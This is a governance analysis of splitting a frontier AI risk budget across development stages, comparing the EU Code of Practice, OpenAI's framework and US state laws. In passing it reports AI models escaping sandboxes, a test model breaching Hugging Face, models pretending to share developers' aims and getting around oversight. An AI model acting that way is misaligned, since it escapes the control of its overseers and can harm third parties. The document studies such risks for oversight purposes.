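Their example starts with a single claim, that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They then consider two hazards, dangerous knowledge about weapons and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. For each hazard, they collect evidence from development, deployment and the period after deployment, but the conclusion is still about the whole system. Someone would still have to estimate the remaining risk.

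The criticism is more persuasive against separately approved safety cases than against having several gates. A developer has to decide whether to begin training years before some of the evidence about deployment exists. It could meet the objection by keeping one safety case for the model and updating it at every gate, using forecasts for the later stages until results are available.

### Offsetting one risk with another

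A developer that exceeds its limit in one place may want to compensate elsewhere, under the "globally at least equivalent" principle that Ziosi and colleagues describe. Such trades can save money, but they require a common measure of harm, and even the unit used in the example isn't a very good measure.

Suppose a developer accepts 10 more units of biological risk and removes 10 units of cyber risk. The total stays the same, because all events above 1,000 deaths count equally in this unit. But if the cyberattack would kill 1,000 people and the biological attack a million, the trade removes 0.01 expected deaths a year and adds 10. The regulator could require separate accounts for events of different sizes, or it could also measure expected deaths and require that neither they nor the total number of units rise.

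Extreme outcomes make any exchange rate doubtful. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity might appear infinite. They suggest handling this with the British rule on grossly disproportionate costs. That rule doesn't solve the problem by itself, because no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. A separate limit for extinction, with no offsets allowed, would be easier to apply.

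Uncertainty is another reason for caution. Suppose the new risk is probably 10 units but could be as high as 20, while the reduction is probably 15 but could be as low as 8. The best guesses support the trade, but a cautious comparison of 20 with 8 does not. The US Clean Air Act generally requires a margin in areas with unhealthy ozone levels. A company that builds a large new source of pollution there must obtain more than one tonne of reductions for each tonne it adds, and the ratio rises to 1.5 to 1 in the worst areas.

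Offsetting risks against benefits is harder still. Caputo and colleagues agree that the benefits of AI deserve consideration, but they find no good way to compare economic growth, or less loneliness, with deaths in a terrorist attack. They would leave benefits out of the tiers until measurement improves. A regulator can still consider benefits when it sets the total limit, where others can at least see the judgement. If a release team could subtract benefits later, it could approve almost any risk by making an optimistic forecast.

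### Matching the limit to the interaction

| How the contributions behave | Suitable limit |
|---|---|
| They add, and each team can estimate its own | Fixed shares |
| A later contribution depends on a few earlier choices that someone can check | Conditional shares |
| A known pair of choices is dangerous only in combination | A rule against the pair, with a cap on the total |
| Several choices multiply one another's effects | One cap, re-estimated at every gate |
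| Several safeguards can fail for the same reason | One cap, with a joint estimate of their failure |
| Two stages offer attackers alternative routes | One cap, with a joint estimate for all the routes |
| A decision opens later risks and nobody can undo it | A charge for all the later risk, before the decision |
| A reduction elsewhere compensates for a new risk | An offset, only for comparable harms and with a margin for error |

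## Assigning the shares and keeping the account

Whichever limit a regulator chooses, a particular person or company has to be responsible for keeping to it. If downstream use is allotted 20 units and nobody can say how many each company has used, the allotment is only a forecast of use, not a limit on it.

### Who can hold a share

A suitable holder of a share can reduce the risk, can find out when it rises, and has something to lose by exceeding the share. The original developer usually meets these conditions for its own work, although a large developer may consist of several legal entities. For example, OpenAI makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's SB 53 and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's code of practice.

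A company that modifies the model could hold a share for its own changes. Few modifiers take on a developer's duties under EU law, because most fall below the one-third threshold, so the original developer would usually have to assign the share by contract.

The same is true of a company that only deploys the model. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, buying an ordinary AI application does not automatically bring a business under New York's rules for developers. Tam's *United States*, an overview of the new American laws, advises businesses that use frontier models to check their contracts for safety and reporting duties, restrict what the AI system can do, and set up a way to suspend it. A company that did all this could probably keep to a share, but it would be following a lawyer's advice, not a legal duty.

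Anonymous users of published weights can't hold a share, because nobody can give them a limit or penalise them for exceeding it.

### A share without a holder

The risk from anonymous users still counts towards the total, as part of the release team's estimate.

Suppose a developer publishes the example's model with an estimate of 50 units for release and all later use, and new techniques then raise that estimate to 75. With 20 units for the first stage and 10 for fine-tuning, the total is now 105, which exceeds the limit of 100. The developer could get back under the limit by reducing its internal use of the model, but if it has gone out of business, nobody can make that reduction. A regulator with an industry-wide limit could lower other developers' allowances, while a regulator with a separate limit for each model could only record the excess.

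American state laws also leave some harm unassigned. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the Illinois, California and New York laws exclude harm caused by a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. Several models could each contribute too little to be "material", leaving no developer responsible for their combined effect.

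The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers to protect a model's weights against theft until they publish or securely delete them. The duty therefore covers a model that the developer has retired or refused to release, unless it is less capable than some model with public weights. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* also includes storage in its definition of catastrophic risk. The EU duty ends at publication because the weights can no longer be stolen, although the risk from them may then rise.

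### What the EU's code requires

The Code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act's duties for models that pose systemic risk. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have those duties, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

Signatories to the Code must assess risk continuously throughout a model's life, including development. They run lighter tests at trigger points, which they can define by time, training computation, development stage or user access. At a minimum, they also carry out a full assessment before putting the model on the market and again when its risks may have changed materially. A developer could use the gates between stages as its trigger points. But the lighter tests don't have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations, so a training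 team might pass its gate on much weaker evidence than a release team.

Under the Code, a signatory may proceed only if it finds each identified risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. It may estimate these risks in terms such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of numbers, but such estimates can't be added up or divided among teams.

The signatory must also include a safety margin that allows for changes in the risk (such as later gains in capability), weaknesses in the assessment (such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities) and safeguards that stop working. The reserve in the example must allow for largely the same things, but also for interactions between stages, which the Code doesn't list. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

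Before a model goes on the market, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report that justifies accepting the risk and lists foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The developer must update the report if it has reason to believe that something has seriously weakened the justification. Possible causes include further training, new tools, and an incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the update before offering the new version.

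For its most capable models, the developer must also provide an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, had argued that six-monthly reports on whether companies' safety frameworks were adequate and being followed would divert safety staff into redundant paperwork. The final Code requires those assessments once a year, or sooner if there is a problem, but keeps the six-month rule for model reports. Fixed dates are useful for a budget because a scheduled update can reveal changes that nobody noticed at the time.

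### How OpenAI's framework compares

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU Code. Its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks. The new document is also the public summary of OpenAI's framework for EU purposes, so the full EU framework may contain stricter rules.

| Subject | EU Code | OpenAI's public framework |
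|---|---|---|
| Assessment before release | Continuous through development | "May take place" during development |
| Models covered | Those in development, on the market or in use | Those deployed externally, and "in some cases" internally |
| Safety margin | Required when judging each identified risk | "Appropriate" margins; OpenAI has treated a threshold as crossed when it could not rule this out |
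| Six-monthly update | Required unless capabilities, propensities (how a model tends to behave) and affordances (what it can access and do) are unchanged, or another exception applies | OpenAI decides whether to update; unnecessary if capabilities have not "materially" changed, or another exception applies |

Internal use is the most important difference for a budget. OpenAI includes internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. A model under test, such as the one that breached Hugging Face two months after the framework appeared, doesn't clearly belong in either category. So most of the first stage's 20 units in the invented example could fall outside the public framework.

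OpenAI's practice now goes further than that document. In November OpenAI wrote that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and that it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its training environment. The framework's wording still matters because California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note, however, that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

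The update rules also differ. If OpenAI gave an unchanged model access to employees' email, the model's affordances would change but its capabilities would not. Under the Code, that change alone would rule out this exception to the six-monthly update. It would not rule out the exception in OpenAI's framework, although the company also promises an update if new uses materially increase the risk.

OpenAI applies a safety margin when it is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026, Astra's test results were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, before reaching a final judgement, the company paused work on the model where that work did not meet stricter security requirements. This margin suits a yes-or-no threshold, but it can't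 show whether a model uses 30 units or 60.

### The record each stage passes on

The Code warns that by the time a company learns of a serious incident, the information that would explain it may already be scattered, lost or overwritten. The reasons behind a budget can also be lost between stages, and the release team may need to know why the training team chose a figure a year earlier. The table shows an invented record that the research staff could give the fine-tuning team.

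| Entry | Invented content |
|---|---|
| Estimate | 20 units in each year of use, above the level without AI |
| Uncertainty | 5% chance that the true figure exceeds 60 |
| Assumptions | The company hosts the model, nobody has copied the weights, and internal use stays at its present level |
| Safeguards relied on | Sandboxes without internet access, and monitoring of all tool use |
| Events that require a new estimate | A sandbox escape here or at another company, a flaw in the monitoring, a new tool, or a plan to publish the weights |

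The record should state the baseline because companies use different ones. One of OpenAI's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, while one of Anthropic's uses a world with the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A team that combined estimates based on those two baselines would be adding different quantities.

Listing the safeguards helps the developer find shared causes of failure. Suppose each of the four teams gives an upper figure three times its estimate, with a 5% chance that the true figure is higher. The upper figures add up to 240 units. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four stages exceed their upper figures is 1 in 160,000. If all four teams relied on the same flawed test, the chance could be as high as 1 in 20.

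The fine-tuning team should reject a record that assumes the company will host the model if executives already plan to publish the weights. The Code requires developers to keep their main technical documentation for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, and incident records for at least five. People may still be using copies of published weights after that, so developers should keep the budget's records for as long as anyone can use the model.

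### After an incident

In the invented example, the stages are using all 80 of their units when a model under test escapes its sandbox. The model does little damage, but the research staff conclude that the sandbox is much weaker than they thought, and double the first stage's estimate from 20 to 40. The total is now 40 + 10 + 30 + 20 = 100 units, which is still within the model's limit but uses up the whole reserve.

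The developer could carry on for the short time it takes to choose a better option, since the reserve exists partly to cover errors like this one. Carrying on for longer doesn't make sense, because any further error would take the model over the limit, and an incident is a reason to expect more errors.

It could pause work at the first stage and repair the sandbox. At the invented costs used earlier, removing 20 units at that stage would cost $60 million, compared with $120 million at release. The lower figure is somewhat suspect because it comes from the staff who had just overrated the sandbox. Restricting customers' access would cost more but might be faster.

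Holding back the release would remove up to 50 units, including those from downstream use, but it would leave the 40 units at the stage where the incident happened. The regulator could also raise the limit, but if it did so whenever a developer reached it, the limit would no longer restrain anyone.

OpenAI used two of these options in 2026. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused some frontier work that could run code or reach the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. It also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning intended for deployment, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Later it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Amelia Glaese, who oversees research and safety at the company, said staff could not proceed until the new requirements were met.

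The breach also made OpenAI realise that its existing safety assumptions were not strong enough, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The developer in the example should likewise check the other stages' records to see whether they relied on the assumption that failed. If the release estimate relied on the same monitoring and rose from 30 to 40, the total would be 110, and the developer could no longer carry on.

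Regulators will often hear of an incident before anyone has a new estimate. Under the EU Code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and two days if the model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. New York allows 72 hours for critical safety incidents and California allows 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois allows 72 hours, but only 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, as the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) explains. The developer should enter a cautious provisional figure immediately and lower it if the evidence allows.

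### If every estimate is ten times too low

Suppose there was no incident, but all four original estimates were too low by a factor of ten. The true figures are 200, 100, 300 and 200 units, or 800 in total. Moving 5 units from the release share to the training share would not change that total. To allow for an error of this size, the regulator would have to limit the stages' combined estimates to 10 units and keep 90 in reserve.

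Estimates for AI could easily be this far off. Ziosi and colleagues find that frontier AI lacks a stable scientific consensus, which they attribute to rapid change. In SaferAI's work on cyberattacks, estimates from simulated experts differed widely from those of human experts. In the late-2025 expert survey, each of 18 risks, even when divided equally among ten models, implied at least 25 times the 80 units that the four teams report. However, the survey defined catastrophe more broadly.

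The shares can still be useful if all the estimates are wrong by the same factor. Release would still be three times as risky as fine-tuning, and the developer would still know where a safety measure removes the most risk for its cost. But if only the fine-tuning estimate were ten times too low, the true risk from fine-tuning would be 100 units, more than the other three stages combined, and the developer would be spending its safety money in the wrong places. Until the estimates improve, measures that would clearly reduce risk under any plausible estimate deserve more attention than small adjustments to the shares.

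### How the account fails

Even good estimates can't protect the total if people misuse the account.

| Failure | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting one activity into several | Many entries just below the size that requires a review | A running total for each model, including work by related companies |
| Moving risk to an unregulated stage | One stage's estimate falls while similar work grows elsewhere | Reports on internal use as well as released products |
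| Estimating low | Estimates just under the share, or more near misses than forecast | A second estimate by outsiders, and a comparison of forecasts with events |
| Spending the reserve early | Withdrawals for planned work | Approval by someone outside research and product teams |

A company can't avoid New York's law by splitting training into two steps or setting up a subsidiary. As the National Law Review explains, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the law's compute threshold, and affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million above which a developer has extra duties. These rules determine which developers the law covers, and a risk budget would need a similar running total for the risk itself. That total should also stay the same when someone redraws the boundary between stages, which it did not under the Starship waiver.

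If a regulator looks only at released products, a developer can delay a release and use the model heavily inside the company instead. New York requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and Illinois also requires regular summaries. The EU's Model Report must describe how the developer uses the model to build, oversee or evaluate other models. A budget could easily omit that use because customers don't see it.

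Underestimates of risk are harder to detect, since a model with a true risk of 200 units a year would still most likely cause no disaster for centuries. Near misses happen more often, so they can reveal an underestimate sooner. Suppose a team forecasts two sandbox escapes a year and eight occur. If the forecast were correct and the escapes independent, the chance of eight or more would be about 1 in 900. The team should then raise its estimate, even if none of the escapes did any harm.

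Other checks depend on access to the evidence. The EU Code requires developers' reports to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can judge the results for itself. Staff may also know that an estimate is too low, and Illinois requires large developers to maintain an anonymous internal reporting process and send monthly updates to employees who use it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

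To protect the reserve, someone needs the authority to refuse withdrawals. A developer can meet the EU Code's requirement for clear responsibilities partly by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. That executive would be a natural choice to hold the reserve. Yet in the policies that Stelling and colleagues scored, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic described a similar position in detail.

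### Which laws require an independent audit

As of early December 2026, Illinois is the only one of the three states with comparable frontier AI laws that requires independent audits of large developers. The annual requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law and assesses its internal compliance controls.

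An audit of that kind could find that a developer skipped a required assessment or failed to follow its own framework. But it could still approve a developer that followed every procedure and produced an estimate ten times too low. To check a budget, the auditor would also have to redo some of the estimates and trace the assumptions from one stage to the next.

California regulates AI auditors but does not require developers to hire one. Two laws signed in September 2026 require auditors to register with the state from 2029 and bar them from reviewing their own earlier work. Auditors also may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible at the developer for the subject being audited. The governor has since ordered the state to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*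 says that an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability, which gives developers some reason to pay for one. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims.

New York doesn't require audits either, but a new state-funded centre at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help review the frameworks that companies submit. Several bills in Congress would require audits nationwide, but Tam reported in late November that none had become law.

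In the EU, the Code requires signatories to have qualified outside evaluators assess their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes two exceptions, for a model already shown to be comparably safe and for a developer that can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Testing the model bears more directly on a risk estimate than checking the company's procedures would.

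Six American companies have also promised the White House, in a voluntary accord, that they will hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026 and set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik, quotes the White House statement at some length, but the quoted parts don't mention a limit on total risk for the auditor to check.
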